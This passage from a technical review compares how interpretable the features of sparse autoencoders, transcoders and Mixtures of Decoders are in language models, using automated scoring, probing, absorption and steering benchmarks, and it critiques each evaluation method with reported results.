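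*C²R* (2026), which proposes a training method for SAEs, includes a newer comparison of human and model judgments. Three people repeated the describing and predicting steps for 30 SAE features from Gemma-2-2B, making 450 predictions each. Their answers matched those of GPT-5-mini 97.3 percent of the time, and the resulting scores had a correlation of 0.74. The agreement rate may somewhat overstate the model's similarity to people, because two judges who both answer "inactive" for most passages will often agree even if they understand the feature differently. The study makes it more plausible that a language model can stand in for a human at this task, but it did not cover transcoders or test whether the task measures the right thing.

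### The scores of transcoders, skip transcoders and SAEs

The main comparison is by Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*. They trained SAEs, transcoders and skip transcoders on the same MLP layers, with the same text, width and K, then scored about 500 features of each with detection and fuzzing, and 50 with simulation. They gave the explainer four passages from each tenth of the activation range, and tested its explanations on five from each tenth plus 50 inactive passages. Each cell below gives the scores for the SAE, the transcoder and the skip transcoder, in that order.

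| Model, number of features, K | Detection (%) | Fuzzing (%) | Simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M, 32,768, K = 32 | 70.2 / 78.7 / 80.9 | 74.6 / 85.4 / 86.4 | 0.28 / 0.46 / 0.47 |
| Pythia-160M, 32,768, K = 64 | 67.2 / 77.5 / 81.1 | 71.8 / 83.7 / 86.9 | 0.30 / – / 0.42 |
| Pythia-410M, 65,536, K = 32 | 72.7 / – / 83.8 | 78.4 / – / 89.5 | 0.35 / – / 0.51 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, 131,072, K = 32 | 71.7 / – / 79.4 | 77.2 / – / 85.7 | 0.34 / – / 0.44 |
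| Gemma 2 2B, 131,072, K = 32 | 75.8 / – / 79.6 | 80.5 / – / 84.6 | 0.35 / – / 0.44 |

The SAE scores lowest in every row and on every measure. The skip transcoder does slightly better than the plain transcoder where both have scores, so the linear path does not seem to make the features harder to describe. The gap between the SAE and the skip transcoder is 11 to 15 points on the Pythia models but about 4 on Gemma.

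Ye and colleagues also ran an automated test on the Gemma layer that their rater had examined, and the gap nearly disappeared, with the transcoder scoring 0.790 and the SAE 0.782. These scores are not on the same scale as those in the table. The test is a form of detection with 14 passages per feature, of which, by their description, exactly two are active. A scorer that always answered "inactive" would get 12 out of 14 right, or 0.857, which is higher than either score. The sparse layers also differed. Ye and colleagues used ready-made ones with about 16,000 features, around 90 to 100 of them active on a token, whereas those of Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose had 131,072 features with 32 active.

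Oddly, Ye and colleagues' human rater found nearly twice as many interpretable features in the transcoder as in the SAE, while the language model's average scores were almost the same for both. The test is so lopsided that an average over it may not distinguish the two well.

In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) tested how much the procedure matters by scoring SAE features from Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B while varying the text collection, the random sample of passages, the explainer and the wording of the description. On every measure, these choices together accounted for more of the variation in scores than the type of SAE did. For simulation on Pythia-160M, the random sample alone accounted for 59 percent and the SAE type for less than 7 percent.

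Scores for single features were the least repeatable. Van der Ben and colleagues measured what share of the variation in scores came from stable differences between features. A share of 1 means that a repeat would give the same scores, and anything under 0.5 is poor. For detection, their most stable measure overall, this share was 0.18 on Pythia-160M and 0.07 on Apertus-8B when they drew a new random sample. Averages were much more stable, with mean detection scores on Pythia-160M staying between 0.655 and 0.688 across four text collections.

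The comparison by Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose is fairly reliable because every layer went through the same procedure and the results are averages over hundreds of features. Comparing their results with those of Ye and colleagues is much riskier. A feature that scores high on one sample of passages may score lower on another, which matters because researchers tracing a computation usually want to rely on the scores of particular features.

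Another weakness of fuzzing is that one can pass the test without looking at the description. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) found this in 1,001 stored fuzzing runs for features of a GPT-2 SAE. The software had put an average of 3.6 marks on each inactive passage and 1.9 on each active one. A rule given the number of marks on inactive passages, which labeled a passage "active" whenever its number differed, reached a balanced accuracy of 0.969. The language models that had read the descriptions reached 0.838. A current version of delphi, the software that Paulo, Mallen and colleagues released, has a similar flaw because it always marks the same position in an inactive passage.

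The results in the table above still hold. Chen found no sign that the scorers were using the number of marks, and equalizing the number of marks did not change one scorer's results. The transcoders also do better on detection, where the scorer sees no marks. Chen also found that a simulation score fell from 0.331 to 0.013 when the scorer received a different feature's description, so the descriptions do carry information. But a fuzzing score of 85 percent is not by itself evidence that a description is right.

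### Does the advantage come from reading the input?

Whether a feature is active depends only on its encoder. A transcoder's encoder reads the MLP layer's input, while Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose's SAEs read its output. Their transcoder features may therefore be easier for people to describe just because they come from the input, not because the transcoder imitates the MLP.

If an SAE trained on the layer's input had features as readable as a transcoder's, that readability would be evidence about the vector that enters the layer, not about what the layer does with it.

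The 2024 test fits this explanation. Dunefsky and colleagues used an SAE on the MLP's input so that both sets of encoders would read the same vectors, and the result was close to a tie. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues also report that SAEs on the residual stream, the running vector from which the MLP takes its input, score slightly better than SAEs on MLP outputs, but this difference is too small to account for a gap of 11 points.

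The Gemma results fit this explanation less well. The SAE that Ye and colleagues used also read the MLP's output, but its automated score was almost the same as the transcoder's. Reading the output is therefore not enough to produce a large gap in every test, and other differences, such as the number of active features or the scoring method, must play some part. This is weak evidence against the explanation, because the automated test was blunt and the human rater did see a gap. A proper test would train an SAE on the input, an SAE on the output and a transcoder for the same MLP, with equal width and K, and score them the same way.

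### Cross-layer transcoders

*Circuit Tracing* reports two other automated measures for cross-layer transcoders, both of which Anthropic had described in August 2024. In the sort test, Claude sees the texts that most strongly activate each of two features, then decides which of the two features a further text activates. In the contrastive test, Claude writes pairs of sentences that are as alike as possible, except that only one involves a given concept, such as photosynthesis or sarcasm. The researchers find features that are active on only one sentence of a pair. Claude then looks at the texts that most strongly activate one of these features and guesses which sentence activates it. Random guessing would be right half the time in both tests.

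These tests require finer distinctions than detection does. The Anthropic team designed the contrastive test after finding, for example, that a "flower" feature might be active on a description of one kind of flower and not another. The sort test can use pairs of closely related features to show whether their meanings can be told apart.

Cross-layer transcoders scored higher than ordinary transcoders trained layer by layer, and both scored higher than the model's own neurons. Larger cross-layer transcoders also scored higher than smaller ones. The results are published as plots, so there are no numbers to compare with those in the table above.

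The rise with size is limited evidence that larger layers are more interpretable. In 2024 Anthropic chose measures that improved as SAEs got larger or trained for longer, assuming that a lower training loss means better features. Measures chosen this way will tend to favour larger layers. This is less of a problem for the comparison between the two designs, although the measures would still favour the one with the lower training loss. Anthropic also warned that the tests capture only one notion of interpretability and are probably too coarse to distinguish SAE variants of similar quality.

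In their case studies, the Anthropic researchers sometimes started from automated labels but generally found human labels more reliable. They could check the human labels for arithmetic features by running all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100 and seeing exactly when each feature was active. They found that they had made numerous mistakes when labelling these features from ordinary text. For instance, they had thought one feature stood for sums ending in 5, but it detected the addition of a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9. They concluded that their labels are typically much too coarse to account for exactly when a feature is active, and suspected that the problem is worse for subjects less tidy than addition.

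### What the scores miss

Both human studies looked only at the texts that activate a feature most. If a feature responded to Polish surnames when strongly active and to various unrelated things when weakly active, neither rater would have noticed. *Circuit Tracing* notes that weak activations are often polysemantic. They still matter because a weakly active feature also adds its decoder vector to the layer's output.

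Paulo, Mallen and colleagues measured how the choice of passages given to the explainer affects its descriptions. Given only the passages that activated a feature most strongly, the explainer wrote short, specific descriptions that did well at ruling out inactive passages but failed increasingly often as activations got weaker. Given passages from the whole activation range, it wrote descriptions that covered more cases but were sometimes too broad to mean much. Researchers who both write and test descriptions on only the strongest passages will miss the failures at weaker activations.

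Descriptions of transcoder features seem to lose less accuracy on weak activations than descriptions of SAE features. Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose found a slower decline for both kinds of transcoder. Accuracy still fell in *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026), which trained sparse layers to capture what changes between a base model and a version of it that is better at reasoning. Across 3,200 features for QwQ-32B, detection accuracy was about 0.80 on the strongest passages and 0.71 on passages drawn evenly from all those where the feature was active.

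The tests are also easier than classifying real text because they use equal numbers of active and inactive passages. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues estimate that a typical SAE feature is active in fewer than one passage in 10,000. Suppose a feature is active in 100 of a million passages, and its description correctly classifies 95 percent of the active passages and 95 percent of the inactive ones. The description would pick out 95 of the active passages, along with about 50,000 inactive ones, so only about one in 500 matching passages would activate the feature. A score of 95 percent is therefore good evidence that the feature responds to something like the description, but almost no evidence that it responds whenever the description applies.

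In *Circuit Tracing*, for example, many features appeared to mean "say 'during'" because they made the model more likely to produce that word. The researchers wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during", and none of these features was active on all twelve. Each was active in a narrower set of contexts than its label described, and the features became narrower as the cross-layer transcoder grew.

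A good feature can also get a low score. A 32-token passage is too short to reveal a feature that depends on something said a page earlier. Other features make sense mainly through their effects on the model's output. One SAE feature in Gemma 2 9B leads the model to produce words related to reputation, but it has no simple description in terms of the preceding text, and its detection score is only 0.6. A low score may therefore mean that the researchers described a feature's inputs when they should have described its effects.

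The scores are too generous to surface patterns. If a feature is active only on semicolons in academic citations, the description "semicolons" will still do very well in fuzzing, because it fits every marked token in the active passages and few of those in the inactive ones. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues suggest comparing fuzzing with detection, since a description that names the right tokens but leaves out their context should score lower on detection. This comparison identifies descriptions that are too broad, but a feature that really does respond to every semicolon, or to the word "the", would still score well. A layer with only such features could get close to perfect scores on all three tests.

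## Probing features for known concepts

Probing works in the opposite direction from automated scoring, which starts from a feature and looks for a description. A researcher picks a concept with labelled examples, such as sports news, then looks for a feature that separates texts with the concept from texts without it. The labels exist before anyone looks at the features, so a vague description can't make a bad match look good.

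### How sparse probing works

Most studies follow the procedure in *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a set of eight tests for SAEs. If hⱼ(x) is the value of feature j on text x, the researcher computes for every feature

sⱼ = | average of hⱼ over texts with the concept − average of hⱼ over texts without it |

A feature that averages 0.9 on sports articles and 0.1 on other articles gets a score of 0.8, the difference between the two averages. One that averages 0.5 and 0.4 gets 0.1. The researcher keeps the one or few features with the highest scores, trains a simple classifier (a logistic regression) on them, and tests it on texts held back from training. With a single feature, the classifier is a cut-off, and every text on one side of it counts as positive.

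Karvonen and colleagues focus on probes that use one feature, because a concept is easiest for a person to use when it maps to a single feature. They note that a model may spread a concept over several features, so a layer may have learned a concept even if its score with one feature is low.

Different studies report accuracy, F1 or AUC. Accuracy is the share of texts the probe classifies correctly. Precision is the share of texts the probe marks positive that have the concept, and recall is the share of texts with the concept that the probe finds. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. AUC is the probability that the probe ranks a random text with the concept above a random text without it, so guessing gives 0.5.

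### The probes on Mixtures of Decoders

Oldfield and colleagues used sparse probing to check whether the better accuracy of MxDs came with a loss of specialised units. They ran 24 tasks from *SAEBench* on layers with K = 32. The tasks cover four news topics, five programming languages, five European languages, eight professions in short biographies, and positive and negative product reviews. For each task, they took the 100 experts or features with the largest difference in means, trained a separate probe on each, and reported the best F1 on held-out text.

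On news topics, the best expert did about as well as the best transcoder feature and better than the best TopK SAE feature. Experts also roughly matched the other methods on the remaining 20 tasks. The SAEs encode the MLP layer's output while the other layers use its input, and this difference could again explain the SAEs' lower scores.

Another ten tasks concerned single tokens. Probes used the features on a person's surname to predict the person's occupation, gender, or whether they were alive. On average, experts did slightly worse than transcoder features on these tasks. The team also looked for features that detect compound words and found none that worked.

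Choosing the best of 100 probes by its held-out score inflates that score, since the top probe wins partly by luck. The inflation should be small for the 24 main tasks, which have 2,000 to 8,000 test texts per dataset, and it applies to every method. A more serious limitation is that Oldfield and colleagues probed each unit's value before the TopK step and averaged it over all tokens in the text.

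Before TopK, the value of expert n on a token is gₙ·x, where x is the layer's input vector and gₙ is the expert's column of the gate matrix. Its average over a text is therefore gₙ·x̄, where x̄ is the average input vector for that text. So the probe only tests whether one of the 21,490 gate directions in GPT-2's MxD separates the average inputs of the two classes. The sparsity step and the expert's own matrix do not affect the result.

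Suppose an expert's value averages 0.8 on sports articles and 0.2 on all others, with little variation, while the 32nd largest value on a typical token is around 3. The probe would score almost perfectly, yet TopK would never keep the expert active. The scores therefore show that the gate has directions related to these concepts, but not whether an expert is active when the concept appears, which tokens it is active on, or what it does when active.

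### Transcoders, SAEs and neurons on the same tests

Ye and colleagues ran the *SAEBench* probes on ready-made SAEs and transcoders, and on the MLP layers' original neurons. They also ran them on the original neurons while keeping only the ten largest activations on each token, and on the neurons of a model with random weights.

| Units probed | Gemma-2-2B, layer 13 | Llama-3.1-8B, layer 16 |
|---|---|---|
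| SAE features | 0.846 | 0.879 |
| Transcoder features | 0.854 | – |
| Neurons | 0.827 | 0.876 |
| Neurons, ten largest activations only | 0.768 | 0.832 |
| Neurons of a model with random weights | 0.798 | 0.837 |

The transcoder's lead of 0.008 over the SAE is too small to be reliable. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) ran these probes five times on the same SAE, changing only the random seed. By that measure, a difference between two single runs is reliable only if it is at least 0.035 with one feature, or 0.012 with five. The transcoder's lead of 0.027 over the neurons passes only the five-feature threshold. It may well be real, because scores around 0.85 suggest that the probes used five features. Chanin's SAE, from a neighbouring layer of the same model, scored 0.722 with one feature and 0.852 with five.

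The random model's score is the most important number in the table. The model was not trained on text, yet its neurons score within 0.06 of the transcoder. Ye and colleagues conclude that probes can pick up unintended signals in the data. That seems plausible, because even a random network turns different words into different vectors, and words alone can distinguish German from English. A score of 0.85 on these tasks should therefore be compared with 0.80 rather than 0.50.

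The table also suggests how much the sparsity step can matter. Keeping only the ten largest activations lowered the neurons' score by 0.059 on Gemma, which put them below the random model. The loss may be smaller in layers trained to be sparse, but Oldfield and colleagues' probes can't show it.

Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose ran the same kind of probe on the layers they had trained. Averaged over six layers of Pythia-160M, the SAEs scored 67.1 percent, the transcoders 68.1 and the skip transcoders 70.0. On Gemma 2 2B, the SAE scored one to four points higher than the skip transcoder at layers 10, 14 and 18. These results show little of the large, consistent advantage that transcoders had in automated interpretability scores. Paulo and colleagues were still surprised that transcoders did about as well as the SAEs, since transcoders aren't trained to preserve information about the text that the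 MLP layer doesn't use.

A larger comparison uses the 113 classification tasks that Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) collected for *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*. The tasks range from sentiment to the New York borough of an address. Chanin found probes on this collection to be the most reliable of the six *SAEBench* tests in the audit. Shabalin and Piotrowski ran them on nine model-transcoder pairs, and the original neurons outperformed the transcoders in all nine. With one unit per probe, the neurons' mean AUC was 0.028 to 0.070 higher. The neurons were clearly better on 70 to 87 of the 113 tasks, and the transcoders were on 6 to 18.

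The neurons' lead doesn't make them better matches for concepts. The neurons apparently kept all their activations, whereas the transcoder's sparsity step had set its features to zero on most tokens. A probe can't use a feature that is zero on two texts to tell them apart, but it may be able to use a neuron's weak activation. Many of the tasks are also broad. A wide transcoder may have separate features for football, tennis and boxing, and a one-feature probe for sport can use only one of them. This would explain why the lead shrank to between 0.012 and 0.031 when probes could use 16 units.

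### The word-pair test

The tasks on which transcoders beat neurons were consistently about particular two-word phrases, so Shabalin and Piotrowski built a larger test from such phrases. They collected word pairs that occurred at least 3,000 times in a billion tokens of web text, then kept the 1,500 whose words appear together most often relative to how common each word is. "Social security" is a typical example.

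Each word pair had its own dataset of 3,200 text samples. Half contained the pair, and the rest contained one word without the other, split evenly between the two words, so a feature that detects just one of the words would fail. The researchers then probed the first six layers of each model.

Even the neurons did very well, with a mean AUC of 0.988, which matches the results for probes with eight neurons. Single neurons in Gemma 3 4B scored between 0.85 and 0.89. But the researchers were not convinced by a high AUC alone that the model had a unit for each pair. So for each pair they took the unit with the best single-unit probe and found the text in a large web collection that activated it most strongly. If the unit stands for "social security", that text should contain the phrase.

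| Model and units | AUC with one unit, by layer | Strongest text contains the pair |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, transcoder | 0.964–0.988 | 75.6% |
| Gemma 3 4B, neurons | 0.854–0.891 | 0.0% |
| Qwen 3 4B, Matryoshka transcoder | 0.977–0.992 | 21.7% |
| Qwen 3 4B, plain TopK transcoder | similar to Matryoshka | 2.6% |
| Qwen 3 4B, neurons | 0.946–0.960 | 0.6% |
| Gemma 4 26B-A4B, neurons in its routed experts | 0.873–0.957 | 20.1% |

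For Gemma 3 4B, this is good evidence that transcoders can find specialised features that the individual neurons lack. It is also some of the best evidence that probe scores are a poor way to tell whether a feature is specialised. The neurons of Qwen 3 4B have higher AUCs than those of Gemma 4's experts, but the texts that activate the Qwen neurons most strongly almost never contain the pair, while a fifth of the top texts for the Gemma 4 neurons do.

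The two Qwen transcoders differ only in training. A Matryoshka transcoder is trained to reconstruct the layer's output both from all its features and from only the first part of its feature list, with cut-offs that vary from step to step. This gives it eight times as many matches as the plain version at about the same AUC. The researchers think the gap in matches comes more from such training choices than from the quality of the features. The 75.6 percent figure therefore applies to one family of transcoders, and others may do far worse.

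A neuron can detect "social security" well even when the text that activates it most strongly is about something else, because all the negative texts in that dataset contain "social" or "security". The probe only has to separate the phrase from others like "social media" and "national security", not from the rest of the language. A neuron that also responds to fifty unrelated phrases would still score well, because none of them is in the test.

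Looking up one text per unit is also a rough check, because a unit might fire most strongly on something odd and still fire mainly on its pair. The probe may also have picked the wrong unit, so a low match rate doesn't prove that a transcoder has no feature for the phrase. Unlike the probe, though, the check tests what else the unit responds to.

### Rare concepts and false alarms

Balanced tests can make probes look better than they are, as they can with automated descriptions. Suppose a concept occurs on 1 token in 1,000, and a feature fires on 99 percent of tokens with the concept and 2 percent of tokens without it. The table compares the feature's results on a balanced test with its results on a million tokens of ordinary text.

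| | Balanced test | Ordinary text |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens with the concept | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| of which the feature fires on | 990 | 990 |
| Tokens without the concept | 1,000 | 999,000 |
| of which the feature fires on | 20 | 19,980 |
| Precision | 98% | 4.7% |
| F1 | 0.985 | 0.09 |

Both columns describe the same feature. It looks like an almost perfect detector in the balanced test, but in ordinary text about 95 percent of its firings are false alarms. Someone reading a random sample of those firings would probably not guess the concept. For even half of the firings to be correct, the false-positive rate would have to fall from 2 percent to about 0.1 percent, which would raise accuracy in the balanced test by only one point.

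Precision and F1 would reveal the problem if researchers measured them on ordinary text. Accuracy would stay at about 98 percent despite the problem, because the feature is inactive on most tokens without the concept. AUC wouldn't reveal it either, because it compares positive and negative texts in pairs and so doesn't depend on how rare the concept is.

Oldfield and colleagues' news probes have a related gap. They compare sports news only with other news, so an expert could get a high F1 while also activating on video games, recipes or computer code.

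### Features that match something near the concept

A probe can also find a feature that only tracks something correlated with the concept. Kantamneni and colleagues described the best single SAE feature for each of their tasks in Gemma-2-9B, and several descriptions clearly didn't match the concept being probed. A feature described as firing on strings of numbers and mathematical notation identified headlines from Obama's presidency with an AUC of 0.78. Another distinguished ChatGPT text from human text with an AUC of 0.82, but fired mainly on full stops and other punctuation. In that dataset, ChatGPT texts more often ended in a full stop and human texts in a space.

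A feature sometimes tracks a concept closely even though its automated description is wrong. The best feature for places in Italy had an AUC of 0.989, but its description was "names of researchers and scientific authors". Probing is a useful check for such errors.

The labels can also be wrong. One feature that seemed to fire on ungrammatical sentences scored only 0.76 on a standard grammar dataset. Many of the sentences where it differed from the labels did look ungrammatical, and a majority vote of three language models rejected 25 percent of the dataset's labels. On those sentences, the feature matched the vote more often than an ordinary probe trained on the raw activations did.

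One feature detects the phrase "living room". It scored 0.99 on English text, but only 0.64 on the same texts translated into French. The researchers then tried the phrase in 15 other languages. The feature was most active on the English version and not active at all on the French one. So it seems to represent the English phrase, or at most living rooms as English texts mention them, rather than the concept a bilingual person would have, and testing on English text alone could not have shown this.

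### Absorption

Features can also fail to fire on some examples of the concept they represent. Absorption is a systematic form of this, in which a general feature does not fire on certain cases because a more specific feature represents the general concept there instead.

Training for sparsity encourages feature absorption, in which a specific feature takes over part of a more general feature's role. For example, a layer may have one feature for words that start with S and another for the word "snake". Both should be active on "snake". But if the "snake" feature's decoder vector also includes the direction for "starts with S", the layer can produce the same output with the general feature off. Using one active feature instead of two lowers the sparsity penalty or, under TopK, frees a place for another feature. The general feature then fires on S-words other than "snake". Karvonen and colleagues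 describe a "starts with S" feature that might fire on 95 percent of such words and fail on an arbitrary 5 percent.

If a "starts with S" feature doesn't fire on "snake", someone reading the layer feature by feature would wrongly conclude that the layer had not represented the word's first letter. The feature's usual label would be accurate whenever the feature fires, but it wouldn't show which words the feature misses.

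To measure absorption, *SAEBench* uses the first letters of words. An ordinary probe first finds the direction that represents the letter. For each word, the test then adds up how much the main features for the letter contribute along that direction, and how much other, absorbing features contribute:

absorption = absorbing features' contribution / (absorbing features' contribution + main features' contribution)

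If the "snake" feature contributes 1.5 and the "starts with S" feature 0.5, the score for that word is 1.5/2, or 0.75. A score of 0 means that the entire contribution comes from the main features.

On Gemma-2-2B, Ye and colleagues measured absorption of 0.087 for the SAE, 0.025 for the transcoder and 0.000 for the neurons. They count this as an advantage of the neurons. The result fits the explanation above, since nothing in the original model's training penalises active neurons. But the random model scored 0.007, so a layer can be nearly free of absorption without having learned any concept.

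The difference between the transcoder and the SAE is well within the margins of error, and Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose found no consistent difference either. In layer 8 of Pythia-160M, they measured 18 percent absorption for the SAE and 83 percent for the transcoder, but in the first layer they measured 96 percent for the SAE and 54 percent for the transcoder. They had not expected transcoders to do better, because a transcoder has a different prediction target but is still trained to be sparse.

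### Features against ordinary probes

If features are concepts, they should also be useful for detecting concepts. Kantamneni and colleagues tested this by comparing probes on SAE features with ordinary probes on the raw activations of Gemma-2-9B, and repeated the main experiments on Llama-3.1-8B. The SAE probes used 16 or 128 features from the last token of each text. The ordinary probes included logistic regression, nearest neighbours and small neural networks.

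They tested whether adding SAE probes to a set of other probing methods improves results. For each task, they picked the method that did best on validation data and recorded its score on test data. When SAE probes were included, one was picked on 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test score fell slightly. SAE probes also brought no average improvement when classes were unbalanced, some labels were wrong, or labelled examples were scarce. Features should help most when examples are scarce, because a probe then only has to find the right feature instead of learning a direction from scratch.

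An earlier Anthropic study found a slight advantage for SAE probes that used all the tokens in a text. Kantamneni and colleagues found a similar advantage. SAE probes beat ordinary probes on 2.2 percent of tasks when both used only the last token, and on 19.6 percent when only the SAE probes could use every token. The figure fell to 8.7 percent when the ordinary probes also had a good way to use every token.

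The failure with few examples is stronger evidence against the idea that each labelled concept has its own feature than against the idea that each feature represents some concept. The features may represent concepts that nobody wrote a dataset for, and as Kantamneni and colleagues point out, even a model's true features might give a probe only a mild advantage. There is even less reason to expect transcoder features to match a given dataset, because they only need to capture what one MLP layer uses to compute its output.

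## Steering and ablating features

Reading and probing both start from the texts on which a feature fires, but those texts don't show how later layers use the vector that the feature adds to the layer's output. A feature's encoder and decoder vectors are separate parameters, and training links them only through the loss. A feature that fires on a concept may make the model write about that concept, suppress something else, or have no noticeable effect.

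*DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026) describes a transcoder feature in FLUX.1[schnell], a transformer that generates images from text. The feature is most active on the word "dog", but its connections to later features suggest that it mainly suppresses features for cats. On prompts for a dog, reversing the feature's contribution never produced a cat in 36 images, and suppressing the dog features produced one cat. Doing both turned the dog into a cat in 36 percent of images. The intervention strengths differed between these experiments, so the comparison isn't controlled, but "suppresses cats" describes the feature's effect better than "dog" does.

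The same study tested whether a feature's activation predicts its effect. FLUX tends to give objects their usual colour, so a "blue pomegranate" often comes out red. The researchers suppressed one "red" feature, either alone or with three others chosen in one of two ways, and a blind annotator judged 240 images for each method. Suppressing the red feature alone gave the requested colour in 56 percent of images. Also suppressing the three features most active on the prompt's words raised this to 64 percent, while instead adding three features traced through their connections to the red feature to the suppressed set raised it to 82 percent.

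Finding out what a feature does requires intervening on it. Ablation sets an active feature to zero, which shows what the output loses. Steering raises a feature's activation, often on text where the feature would otherwise be inactive, which shows what its vector can produce. Steering bypasses the encoder, so it can't show when the feature fires. The effect supports a label only if it matches what reading or probing found.

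### The two steering rules

For a transcoder, Oldfield and colleagues steer feature n with

ŷ = y + λdₙ

where y is the layer's output, dₙ is the feature's decoder vector and λ is the chosen strength. For an MxD, they steer expert n with

ŷ = y + λWₙᵀz

In both cases, this has the same effect as raising the unit's activation or coefficient by λ. The transcoder's added vector is fixed, while the expert's depends on the token and, as in the toy case, can raise an output entry on one token and lower it on another. Only an experiment can show whether an expert still pushes the text towards one recognisable theme.

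### The steering test for Mixtures of Decoders

Oldfield and colleagues ran that experiment on layers with K = 32. They took the first 100 features or experts of each layer, which avoids picking out impressive ones, and steered with each separately at λ = 100. Each time, the model generated ten 32-token continuations of "Let's talk about". Two language models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 4 Scout, then gave each set two scores from 0 to 1, one for whether the texts shared a concept, theme, style or structure, and one for grammatical fluency.

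The MxDs and the other sparse layers had similar average scores and a similar trade-off between a shared theme and fluent text. The researchers published the averages only as a plot. The result suggests that an expert can steer different continuations toward a shared theme even though the vector it adds changes from token to token.

The steering test doesn't show that the direction matches the expert's label, because the judges saw only the continuations, not the texts that activate the expert. An expert that activates on basketball but steers the model to write ten fluent paragraphs about cooking would get a perfect score on both scales. The shared-theme scale also counts style and structure, so ten texts that repeat the same word could score highly on it, though not on fluency.

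The test also lacks a comparison with random vectors. Steering ten continuations with the same large vector might give them something in common, whatever the vector is. Using the same λ doesn't make the steering equally strong, because decoder vectors and expert outputs can have different norms.

A better test would ask a judge to match the continuations from several features with the texts that activate each feature. Oldfield and colleagues meant to check that the features contribute to the model's output in a predictable way. Their results support the claim that the features contribute, but they didn't test whether anyone could predict the contribution from a feature's label.

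### Changing one attribute and leaving the others alone

Ye and colleagues used two benchmarks that specify what an intervention should change. One of them, RAVEL, involves editing one attribute of an entity while preserving the others. For example, an edit might aim to change Japan's continent but leave its capital as Tokyo. The causality score is the probability that the edit changes the target attribute, and the isolation score is the probability that all the other attributes stay the same.

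Higher scores are better on both measures. Ye and colleagues' results table marks causality with a downward arrow, as if lower were better, but this contradicts their definition and their description of the low causality scores as a weakness.

Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts with a classifier trained on data in which two things go together, such as profession and gender. The researchers set to zero the K features that contribute most to the unwanted signal, then test the classifier on data without the correlation:

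SCR = (accuracy after ablation − original accuracy) / (oracle accuracy − original accuracy)

The oracle is a classifier trained on the true concept. If the original accuracy is 60 percent, the oracle reaches 90 percent, and ablation raises accuracy to 65 percent, the score is 5/30, or about 0.17. Higher scores are better here too, and a negative score means that the ablation lowered accuracy.

The table gives each score with a margin of two standard errors. The neurons are those of the original MLP layer.

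| Units | RAVEL isolation | RAVEL causality | SCR, K = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, SAE | 0.985 ± 0.027 | 0.002 ± 0.006 | 0.170 ± 0.191 |
| Gemma-2-2B, transcoder | 0.940 ± 0.040 | 0.010 ± 0.017 | 0.104 ± 0.178 |
| Gemma-2-2B, neurons | 0.952 ± 0.035 | 0.012 ± 0.021 | 0.041 ± 0.094 |
| Gemma-2-2B with random weights, neurons | – | – | 0.004 ± 0.022 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, SAE | 0.993 ± 0.016 | 0.002 ± 0.007 | 0.219 ± 0.323 |
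| Llama-3.1-8B, neurons | 0.955 ± 0.044 | 0.007 ± 0.012 | 0.048 ± 0.070 |
| Llama-3.1-8B with random weights, neurons | – | – | 0.053 ± 0.239 |

The transcoder's edits changed the target attribute about once in 100 attempts, and the SAE's about once in 500. This makes the high isolation scores almost meaningless, because an edit that did nothing would score 1. The SAEs have the best isolation and the worst causality, as one would expect if their edits did less.

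Every causality and SCR score is within its margin of error of zero, so the scores can't rank the methods. SCR also depends heavily on K, ranging from below 0.1 to above 0.4 as K changes. Ye and colleagues therefore treat it as supplementary and give more weight to RAVEL, which they found consistent across models, although a causality score can also be consistent because almost every edit fails.

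These failures don't necessarily mean that the features are bad. All the units in the table belong to a single MLP layer, and the residual stream can carry the same fact past that layer. Suppose the vector entering the layer already has a component of 5 in the "Asia" direction, and the MLP adds 1. Ablating a perfect "Asia" feature in a transcoder would remove only the 1, and later layers would still receive the 5.

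For the same reason, some tests of concept erasure don't carry over from SAEs to replacement layers. An SAE on the residual stream after the layer represents all 6 units, so deleting its "Asia" feature can remove the concept from everything that follows. Deleting the feature from a replacement layer, or from an SAE trained on the MLP's output, can remove only what that one MLP adds. Some erasure tests train a classifier on a vector, delete a feature from the SAE's copy of that vector, and run the classifier again. A transcoder's output isn't a copy of its input, so a classifier trained on the input can't be used on the output.

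### Simple steering methods

Even if a feature steers the model well, another vector may steer it better. Ye and colleagues cite *AxBench* (2025), a benchmark on which simple methods that use a model's activations steered better than SAE features. Transcoders probably have the same problem to some degree, because steering with a transcoder feature also means adding a fixed vector, and transcoder training doesn't reward vectors that are good for steering. However, the benchmark result is only indirect evidence about transcoders, and it is harder to extend to MxDs because an MxD expert adds a different vector on each token.

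Performing worse than a simple method at steering matters a lot to someone who wants to control a model, but less for the claim that features are concepts. A simple method can use labelled examples to build a vector for exactly the concept one wants, while a sparse layer limits the choice to the features that training produced. A feature could be a real step in the model's computation and still be less effective for changing the subject of a text.

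### The greater-than ablation

The case studies test more specific predictions than a shared theme. In 2024, Dunefsky and colleagues ran an early case study on GPT-2 small, using prompts like "The war lasted from 1737 to 17". A sensible continuation must be two digits above 37. Earlier research had found that MLP layer 10, the second to last, was important for this task.

The researchers ran all 100 prompts with starting years from 1700 to 1799. They ranked the layer's transcoder features, and separately its original neurons, by how much their activations varied across the prompts. For each ranking, they set all but the top k units to zero and measured the total probability the model gave to later years minus the total it gave to earlier ones.

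With fewer than 24 units, the transcoder did better than the neurons. A handful of features recovered most of the original model's performance, though even the full transcoder didn't recover all of it. Each of the three features that varied most fired on starting years in a certain range and raised the scores of the years that follow. These effects were what the task required, though they differed from the concepts the features fired on.

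Performance fell sharply when the researchers added the 24th feature. Unlike the top three, it raised the scores of all years about equally, which they thought might explain the drop. That explanation is incomplete, because adding the same amount to every year's score leaves the years' relative probabilities unchanged. The researchers also plotted the results without this feature, and the transcoder performed better. But they removed it after seeing the drop, so the original curve is the fairer test.

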